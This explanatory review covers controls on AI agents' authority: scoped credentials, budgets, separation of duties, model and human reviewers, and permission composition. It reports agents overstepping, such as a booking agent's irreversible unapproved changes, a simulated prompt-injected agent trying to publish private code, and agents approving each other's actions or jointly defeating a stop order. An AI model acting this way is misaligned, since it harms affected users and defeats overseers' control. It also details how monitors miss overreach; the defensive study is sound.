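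Yu and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protection from someone who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. In their test, a call through the protocol took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. They ran the test on one machine with a simulated passkey, so these times don't include the time Dana would spend reading.

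The time Dana spends approving requests could be the main drawback. An agent that makes 200 calls a day can't ask her about each one, so SUDP allows standing grants for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. A misled agent can use a standing grant repeatedly within its scope. The protocol also doesn't stop Dana from approving a foolish order, since it guarantees only that the custodian carries out what she saw.

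### Why agents are harder than programs

An ordinary program does much the same thing every day, so someone setting permissions for a payroll system can list the tables it reads and the payments it makes, then refuse everything else. An agent's permissions are harder to list in advance because it chooses its steps as it goes, and what it finds halfway through may change what it needs.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work in repositories. With one common kind of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. A token limited to that task would be safe, but it would not be enough if the user then asked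 the assistant to fix a faulty build, which means writing code, or to work in another repository.

A user's instructions don't specify which permissions an agent needs. "Triage these tickets" states a goal, which a person or program has to turn into a list of operations. Surapani and colleagues point out that a standard permission such as "read files" doesn't specify which files, for what purpose or who may see the results. They describe PAuth, a system that works out permissions from the wording of a request, but the wording can be ambiguous, and an attacker who can alter it may get broader permissions.

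In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia made unapproved changes to a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, cited the case as an example of an agent doing what the user asked in a way the user hadn't approved. A permission to "manage bookings" would have covered both changes. A narrower permission would have had to separate the user's bookings from other people's, which the gym's software may not have supported.

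Deployers tend either to grant broad permissions at the start or to have the agent ask for each extra one. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but a check that users almost always approve is weak protection. Deployers also can't count on agents to restrain themselves. Another study the paper cites tested 11 agents across 544 scenarios, and 6 of them chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

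### A budget for extra authority

Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege* as a compromise between these two habits. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can obtain more temporarily, within limits set by its owner. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling that forbids certain combinations of permissions altogether. Each temporary permission draws on a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see how much of the budget each option would use before it chooses.

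The price per minute is s × Σ(h × w), summed over everything the agent has borrowed:

- w is the power of a permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests.
- s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains.

In the paper's example, the forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The value of s is 1.5 when the agent has been granted one of the three and 3 when it has been granted two, and the system refuses the third at any price. Giving a permission back doesn't reset the count, because what the agent read may still be in its context.

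The paper describes a coding agent doing two tasks with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. In the first task, the agent repairs a faulty build. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. The agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six at a slightly higher rate, then returns both permissions. This uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. Most of the saving comes from finishing early, since holding both permissions for the same 12 minutes would have used 144.

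In the second task, a public comment contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to another private repository each minute, and the price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. Its budget can't cover a ninth, and the owner receives a single request for access to 22 more. That request looks odd for an agent that is supposed to be summarising comments. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The ceiling blocks both of its attempts to publish.

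These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the mechanism visible, not from a test of an actual agent. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling, not the budget, prevented the leak. The budget limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long, but an agent can copy a repository in seconds. The guarantees also depend on every route to a resource passing through the system that issues the leases, and a password accidentally left in a tool would break that assumption.

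The paper's central idea is that agents would respond to the prices, but nobody yet knows whether they would. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices but have no limit, and agents with an enforced budget. If only the agents with an enforced budget improved, the improvement would come from the limit, and the prices would add little.

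### How to judge these mechanisms

A mechanism that limits an agent's authority should be judged on more than how many attacks it blocks, because an agent with no permissions would resist every attack. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria and propose six: how well a mechanism prevents attacks, how often it refuses legitimate actions (false denials), how much work it makes for users, how much delay it adds, whether it fits the identity systems that organisations already run, and whether it preserves a usable audit trail.

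These criteria conflict. Narrower templates block more attacks but also more honest work, and sending those refusals to a person reduces false denials but takes up that person's time. A test that reports only one of these figures can therefore make almost any mechanism look good. Of the proposals above, SUDP has a measured delay and elastic least privilege has a simulation, but neither paper reports false denials or user burden from people doing real work with agents. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, found a similar imbalance in research on agents up to August 2026. The evidence that agents can reach more tools was stronger than the evidence that anyone can reliably authorise and check what they do.

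### Who has to enforce the rule

An international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced a consensus document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides up the work of limiting an agent's authority. Agent developers should tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity, decide which actions to prohibit altogether, and build checks that run before each tool use. Deployers should adapt those limits to their own setting, specify when the agent needs fresh authorisation, and make sure it doesn't run with excessive rights on its host machine. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Whoever controls the product that people use is responsible for enforcing that isolation.

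On the universities' cluster, North is a deployer and the hosting firm is the cloud platform. North can write narrow rules for its agent, but it needs the firm to keep that agent away from East's files if the rules fail.

Government guidance also favours limiting agents' privileges. Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint advice on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists privilege first among five kinds of risk. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies tell organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that organisations should introduce agents gradually,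 keep them to low-risk tasks, and enforce strict privilege controls with continuous monitoring and human oversight. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also recommends least privilege, with no administrator rights for agents.

The joint advice is not legally binding, and limiting agents to low-risk tasks would rule out much of what North's agent does, such as buying outside compute. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a draft project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that may lead to more detailed instructions. If the project goes ahead, NIST intends to build working examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

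### Who sets the permissions

These mechanisms all enforce limits that somebody has chosen. The cloud company holds the root key, so it can issue a new macaroon with no caveats at any time. In Red Hat's demonstration, whoever configures the policy engine decides what each agent may do. Parkinson and colleagues assume that owners are well-meaning but fallible, and their model does not cover misuse by the people who set ceilings and prices.

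Silverlock observes that people who write access policies may grant too much to avoid support requests. He proposes regular reviews based on the agents' activity logs. If agents never use a permission, the system suggests removing it, and if the same refusal keeps interrupting legitimate work, it suggests a wider template. A policy owner decides whether to accept these suggestions, partly because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine. The reviews should help an honest policy owner who has misjudged what a task needs, but they offer little protection against a dishonest one.

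On the universities' cluster, the policy owner would probably be the hosting firm's administrator, who already runs the accounts. The administrator could change a template to let West's agent cancel North's jobs. When the agent then tried to cancel one, its credential would be valid, short-lived and specific to the task, and the control plane would accept the cancellation.

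## Does requiring a second party stop anyone acting alone?

The hosting firm's administrator could rewrite a template because nobody else had to agree to the change. Separation of duties would require a second person, such as a security officer at East, to approve it first. The rule fails if the administrator has another way to get the same result, and it does little good if the officer approves every request.

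### Counting who has to take part

Chen and colleagues designed AuthorityLens to find out whether there is a way around a second-party requirement. They start from a portfolio, a fixed list of outcomes such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the agent's working folder. For each outcome, they look for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals that can bring about the outcome together but would fail if any one member left.

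Their example of the clerk who pays compensation comes from a comparison of three banks, in which the clerk is called a case handler:

| Bank | What the staff may do | Minimal sufficient coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | The case handler can't make payments | None |
| B | The case handler can pay directly | {case handler} |
| C | The case handler can only request a payment, and a reviewer can only approve it | {case handler, reviewer} |

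In bank C, the case handler, the reviewer and a branch manager could also pay the client together, but that coalition isn't minimal because the first two can do it without the manager. Only the step from A to B gives the bank a new power. If somebody at bank C gave the case handler the password to the payment system, {case handler} would again be a minimal sufficient coalition, even if the reviewer kept approving requests.

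Chen and colleagues derive three measures from these coalitions:

- System Authority, v, is the share of the portfolio that the system can bring about at all. If it can bring about R of N outcomes, v = R/N.
- Authority Separation, m̄, is the average number of principals an outcome requires. If m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, then m̄ = Σ m(x) / R, summed over the R achievable outcomes.
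- Principal Authority, a(p), is how much a single principal p can do. If d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes p, then a(p) = (1/N) × Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over the whole portfolio. An outcome adds 1 if p can bring it about alone, 1/2 if p needs one other principal, and 0 if p is never a necessary member.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode in which it asks the user for approval. Out of 599 outcomes, the assistant can bring about 318 alone and 279 only with the user's approval. The other two can't be achieved. The assistant's Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 457.5/599 = 0.764, and the user's is (279/2)/599 = 0.233. Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467, so the average achievable outcome requires about 1.5 principals. The two principals' scores don't have to add up to 1, because each score measures what that principal can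 do, not its share of a fixed total.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

The 599 outcomes cover files, running programs, networks, accounts, software releases, databases and business applications. Chen and colleagues compared Codex with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and Google's Gemini CLI. They read the source code and ran controlled tests to find every route to each outcome. They treated deletion as the same outcome whether the agent used a built-in editing tool or the shell, a command line that can run almost any program on the machine.

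| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Achievable by one principal | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 1.467 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, default, with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 2.837 |
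| Gemini, auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, auto-edit, with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, "yolo" | 552 | 545 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, "yolo", with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, plan | 76 | 69 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, plan, with model reviewer | 76 | 11 | 1.947 |

Codex's full-access mode adds only two outcomes to those the system can achieve, but it raises the share that the assistant can bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

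OpenCode's plan mode changes neither the number of achievable outcomes nor the average number of parties they require. It blocks the ordinary editing tool, but the agent can still use the shell and delegate to other agents. Gemini's plan mode removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. In Gemini's other modes, its optional model reviewer leaves the achievable outcomes unchanged and adds almost one required party to the average. The increase is slightly less than one because 11 outcomes finish before they reach the reviewer.

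A control therefore prevents an outcome only if it closes every route to it, and it requires a second party only if it adds one to every route that one principal could take alone. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's checks on individual commands didn't cover every route to a deletion. This made no difference outside the working folder, because Codex also runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. OpenCode has no sandbox around its shell, and a similar gap there meant that the user was no longer one of the parties needed to act.

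The measurements apply to particular versions of these products and weight every outcome equally, so reading a file counts as much as replacing a running application. They show which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. If Chen and colleagues missed a route, the agents can do more, or need fewer parties, than the table shows. A more serious limit for judging separation of duties is that a reviewer adds one to the count of required parties even if it never refuses anything.

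### More agents, same authority

A system can have more agents without dividing power more widely. In Codex, an assistant can start helper assistants, which inherit its permissions. In the ask-for-approval mode, the original and each helper score 0.764. With three helpers, four principals can each bring about the same 318 outcomes alone. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication.

Authority separation makes the added agent a necessary participant and lowers the original agent's score. Gemini's assistant scores 0.916 in "yolo" mode. When the model reviewer is switched on, the assistant's score falls to 0.468 and the reviewer scores 0.450.

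An agent's job title is a poor guide to whether authority has been divided or copied. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for looking through code, but it has shell access and scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's Investigator, which can only read, scores 0.115. Codex's model reviewer both divides authority and copies it. The assistant needs the reviewer for 279 outcomes, but the reviewer can also bring about 134 outcomes by itself, most of them reads.

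Suppose North runs three copies of its scheduling agent so that work continues if one crashes. Each copy can spend the €40,000 monthly budget, so an attacker has to mislead only one. If North instead had one agent propose purchases and required a second to approve them, the attacker would have to mislead both, but work would stop whenever either agent crashed.

### Four roles around one agent

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system on this principle and measured what it prevented and what it cost. It divides the path from an idea to its effect among four roles:

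1. The planner drafts an action.
2. The policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 fixed rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers, it refuses.
3. The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log. It can submit an action as a structured record, with an operation from a fixed list and the full location of each file, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command.

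Jing wrote 313 test cases and froze them before evaluating any version of the system. They cover 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 broken components. Of the disguised operations, 117 could run and would do harm if the system let them through. With nothing between the agent and the machine, 98.3% of these succeeded. A simple gate cut the success rate to 43.6%, and the full set of roles cut it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox cut it to 7.7%.

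The sandbox, which removed three-quarters of the remaining attacks, is a least-privilege control rather than a second party, because it limits what a program can reach regardless of who approved it. Separating the roles still let through almost one disguised attack in three in this test.

Jing estimated the 7.7% with a simplified model of the sandbox. When he ran 66 of the relevant cases on the real sandbox, 5 succeeded, or 7.6%. The rates nearly match, but the model had predicted success in five other cases, so it is less accurate than the rates suggest. A direct comparison is better evidence that the sandbox matters. Switching it off let through 45 of 88 operations that it had otherwise stopped, and none changed in the other direction.

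The finished system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of writable folders was shorter than the gate's. Better configuration might therefore reduce these refusals. With only 54 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 5% to 22%.

Jing also tested the easiest alternative, telling the model to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models from different developers, given that instruction in a prompt, permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. Jing's headline figures count a request for confirmation as permission, because Jing assumed that an unsupervised agent might grant its own request. A person present to answer could therefore have stopped some of these operations. When asked about the same case five times, at a setting meant to minimise randomness, the models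 gave the same answer every time in only 49% to 71% of cases.

These results come from one Windows machine, and Jing designed both the defence and the attacks. He also left out agents that collude, although collusion is the classic way to defeat separation of duties.

### Approving the exact bytes, once

Two of the faults Jing found were in the approvals. In an early version, the gate approved a description of an action, and the executor checked only that the description hadn't changed, so the file it was about to run could still change after the approval. In a trial with seven altered files, two deleted a decoy that the system was supposed to protect.

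Jing's remedy binds the approval to the file's exact bytes. The gate records a hash of the file when it approves the action, and the executor recomputes the hash just before execution. If the two hashes differ, the approval is void. With the executor's check added, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering attempts, up from 61.3%.

Approvals also continued to work after use. This is dangerous even if the action is unchanged, because its effect depends on when and how often it happens. An approval to empty a temporary folder on Monday could be reused on Thursday, when the folder holds somebody's results, and Dana's approval of one €1,450 order could be used to pay for ten. The version with reusable approvals blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. Once the executor recorded each approval as used, the system blocked every attempt.

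Other designs use rules similar to those in Yu and colleagues' protocol. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which a person's approval of a build file is a hash of the bytes that person read, so any later edit withdraws the approval. *Approval Laundering* (2026) classifies the ways coding agents run something other than what somebody approved, and proposes a token tied separately to the identity, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time.

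Single-use tokens may not stop someone from reusing an approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that if the issuer tracks only tokens, it may issue a new one for an approval that somebody has already used. The issuer has to keep a lasting record of the approval itself. Even then, a crash during a payment may leave it unclear whether the money was sent. The system can therefore limit how many attempts it admits, but it can't guarantee exactly one payment.

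With all these protections, the reviewer can be sure that what runs is what they approved. They may still have approved something harmful.

### Two models with the same blind spots

Suppose two models check an agent's proposed actions, and the first accepts 10% of the harmful ones while the second accepts 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of harmful actions pass both checks. If the first model accepts every harmful action that the second accepts, 5% pass both, and the first check adds nothing to the second.

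Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The study tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, two models from the same family in the example above would both accept about 2.9% of the harmful actions, and two from different families about 2.2%. A reviewer from another family is slightly better, but 2.2% is still over four times the 0.5% expected if the models were independent.

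In the experiment, the advantage of mixing families almost disappeared. Two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another kind of classifier, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than who made it. The formula also applies to judging an agent's actions, but the percentages may not, because judging fixed statements is simpler.

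Other studies found that models tend to make errors together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three developers, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated across vendors and across two kinds of AI judge, and that the correlation persisted in the vendors' more capable versions. Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine leading models whose votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

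Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides some evidence that review catches more errors when one reviewer is a different model from the one that wrote the work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts that, according to his logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another developer scored no higher than the model reviewing its own work.

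### What the reviewer doesn't know

A capable and independent reviewer can still fail because nobody has told it what the user allowed. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the model reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They gave the agents 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, each with a defined set of things the agent was allowed to change. The reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went outside that set. They also blocked some permitted actions, and the test found no significant evidence that they could tell permitted actions from unpermitted ones.

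Stronger reviewers didn't reliably help. In Codex and Qwen Code, a more powerful model from the same company missed slightly more. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the reviews and the product treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

Most of the errors had a simpler cause: 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the scope, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of the forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. The researchers then reran the tasks from the start with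 that sentence included, and no agent proposed a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs.

Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the same rules they used to mark the answers, so this is close to the best possible result. Real users will sometimes forget a rule or state it badly. Still, writing down the limits helped more than any change of reviewer, and a credential with those limits built in wouldn't depend on a reviewer to enforce them.

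OpenAI's own figures for Codex look much better. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of selected attacks hidden in text the agent had read. These cases involved recognisable dangers such as leaking secrets, whereas Yang and colleagues tested ordinary operations on the wrong person's files. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives in normal use, and the company warns that the reviewer "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

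Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

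### Approval by habit

A person may know what the user allowed, especially if they are the user, but has limited attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, more than the 93% that Parkinson and colleagues cite. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

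Claude Code's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the model alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

Anthropic was arguing for making the model reviewer the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. But the stakes were low throughout, so low stakes don't explain why refusals became rarer as the session went on.

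*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent acted on automatic approval, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

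Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually, another had an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided on each action.

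Participants in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until they were prompted. They usually agreed when prompted, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

In Yan's sample, people who approved each action did slightly better than the automated reviewer, the opposite of Anthropic's result. They faced 18 prompts about familiar matters such as email and payments, rather than dozens of shell commands, and may still have been reading them. Anthropic's data also suggest that people pay more attention to some questions than to others. Its users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

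A human approver is therefore likely to be most useful when there are only a few decisions to make and each is easy to understand. Eisenach and colleagues let an agent go ahead with actions that the system can undo or has confined in advance. For other actions, a second model, which has no tools of its own, discusses the proposed action with the agent and looks for a safer way to do the same work. If they don't find one, a person sees a description of the action's effect instead of the command.

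### When one owner controls both parties

A user who sets up a reviewer for an agent can usually remove it again. In Codex, changing one setting reduces the number of outcomes that need a second party from 279 to zero. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In AuthorityLens's terms, switching off the reviewer is an outcome whose minimal sufficient coalition is {user}, meaning the user can do it alone. The reviewer therefore restrains the agent but not the user, which is usually what the user wants on a personal machine. On a shared cluster, however, the other parties need protection from whoever controls the settings.

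Agents that belong to one owner may also approve each other's work. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, separation of duties works for people because they can't approve their own requests, but agents can by routing them through one another. If North's purchasing agent can start a helper with the right to approve purchases, requiring two agents doesn't stop it from approving its own purchases.

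On the universities' cluster, several people or programs could act as the second party to a template change, and each protects against different things. If a second administrator at the hosting firm has to approve, a single mistake or stolen password is no longer enough to change the template. A manager at the firm could still order both administrators to make the change.

A review agent would cost less than a human reviewer and be available at all hours. But if it runs on the cluster, the administrator can rewrite its instructions or copy its key. If it uses the same provider's model as the scheduling agents, one faulty update could lead an agent to propose a harmful change and the reviewer to accept it. Using another provider's model for the reviewer helps even if both models make similar ordinary mistakes, because no single company could alter both.

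East's security officer is independent of the firm and has a reason to object, since the template might expose East's data. The officer would probably see only a few such changes a month, so could read each one in full. An urgent repair might have to wait while the officer is on holiday, unless the rule accepts a signature from any one of several named people. The officer would also need to sign the exact text of the template, using a key on their own device.

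The administrator still runs the accounts. If the administrator can register a new device in the officer's name or replace the program that checks the signature, the minimal sufficient coalition is {administrator}, as it was before East's approval was required.

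## Can separately approved permissions add up to too much power?

The administrator could get around East's security officer by using the permission to register new devices. Staff who lose their phones need new ones registered, and the hosting firm had sensibly given that job to the administrator, who runs the accounts. Whoever approved the permission was unlikely to think of it as a power over templates. Reviewers who consider one permission at a time will miss such combinations.

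### The classical safety question

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in general whether a principal can ever obtain a right it doesn't have now, given a system's current permissions and the rules for changing them. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the rights in the cells. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs basic operations such as adding a right, deleting one, or creating a new user or file.

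A system is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell of the permissions table that lacks it. An owner deciding whether to share a file would first remove trusted people from the table, because the owner is relying on them not to pass the right on, even though they could.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no method can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a permission system that imitates any such machine. Each square of tape becomes a user, the symbol on it becomes a right that the user holds, and each move of the machine becomes a command. When the machine needs more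 tape, a command creates another user. Somebody obtains a certain right only if the machine reaches its final state, so a method that answered the question about permissions for every system would also answer the one about Turing machines.

Many individual systems are still easy to check. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li describe one in which Alice owns a file that nobody can currently read. Only one command grants the right to read, and whoever uses it must already have that right, so nobody will ever get it. They also found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affected the general result.

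Restricting the commands can make a whole class of systems checkable. Harrison and colleagues found a procedure for checking systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they admitted that this restriction is unrealistic, since creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. If no command can create anything, checking is possible in principle but may take too long to be practical. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system that can be checked in time proportional to its size. The owners of a shared cluster could apply the same idea by limiting which accounts, helpers and access rules agents can create, which would leave fewer combinations to check.

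The table records permissions, however, and not the wider authority an agent gains when it can get another agent to act for it.

### Gatekeeping and composition

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes two ways an agent's power can exceed its own permissions. Gatekeeping is the authority to approve or enable another principal's access to something the agent can't access itself. Composition means that an agent's reach also depends on the abilities of the agents it can influence.

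Suppose three offices at North each approve one permission:

1. The computing service lets the scheduling agent publish a forecast of how long jobs will wait.
2. The finance office lets a budget agent raise the monthly limit on outside computing from €40,000 to €100,000 if the forecast shows waits of more than three days.
3. The purchasing office lets the scheduling agent order machines up to the current limit.

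The budget agent's only evidence for raising the limit is a forecast written by the scheduling agent, which will spend the money. Each permission looks harmless on its own, since a forecast costs nothing, the budget agent can't buy anything, and every order stays within the limit. But if a fault makes the scheduling agent count every job twice, the forecast may show a five-day wait. The budget agent then raises the limit, and the scheduling agent spends an extra €60,000 on machines nobody needs. No agent has broken a rule, and spending more than €40,000 did require two principals, but the scheduling agent in effect made the decision for both.

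Parisel's method for finding such cases starts by drawing arrows between agents. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The method draws an arrow only if the resources they can use are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both, counting down from 0 at the top, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Put the three universities' consortium at level 0, the universities at level 1 and their offices at level 2. North's forecast and its budget belong to different offices of the same university, so D = 1. If F is 1.75 for a sensitive financial record, the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. It would be about 0.05 within one office and 0.88 between two universities. With a threshold of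 0.2, the method would draw an arrow from the scheduling agent to the budget agent.

An agent's effective autonomy is everything that it, or any agent it can reach by following the arrows, is allowed to do. The scheduling agent's effective autonomy includes raising its own spending limit, although no office gave it that permission. A system satisfies Parisel's condition of least autonomy if it passes three tests:

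- No agent's effective autonomy covers resources further apart than a set maximum.
- The organisation has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No path of arrows connects an approver with the agent whose access it approves, in either direction, or exposes agents to combinations of areas that are meant to stay separate.

North fails the third test. In Parisel's own example, an invented company with ten agents, two pairs of agents also fail it, even though each of the four agents is within its individual limits.

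The third test may be too strict for everyday use. The budget agent has to record its decision where the scheduling agent can read it, which also creates an arrow. North would therefore fail even if the forecast came from an independent source, and so would many ordinary approvals between offices. Parisel treats a failure as a reason for review, not as proof of harm, and hasn't measured how many failures would be false alarms. The model also leaves out timing, and its distances don't distinguish reading a record from deleting it.

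North could fix the actual problem by having the budget agent take waiting times from the control plane's records, which the scheduling agent can't edit. A €40,000 cap in the cloud company's credential would also work, provided the budget agent couldn't get the credential reissued with a higher cap.

### Five agents and four emergency powers

Sahoo and Shenk apply this reasoning to a more serious outcome. In their invented defence system, a civilian government has lawfully ordered a high-risk AI workload to stop. Five agents handle planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity and continuity of service. From the baseline state, no agent can defeat the stop order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups (counting single agents as groups) can. The smallest of these 10 has two members.

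The agents also have four emergency powers, each approved by a different office for a plausible reason: a changed list of who may give commands, permission to certify their own work as a priority, renewable credentials, and permission to skip an approval. The offices could grant these powers in 16 combinations, including none. No single power can defeat the stop, but two of the six pairs can, as can every set of three or more, for a total of 7 combinations. Because each dangerous pair involves two offices, neither office would find the problem by reviewing only its own decision.

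Sahoo and Shenk derived these results by hand, without code or an experiment. The figure of 10 in 31 therefore does not measure how often real systems fail or predict what real agents would do. The results do show that every agent in a system can pass its own review even though the system as a whole is unsafe.

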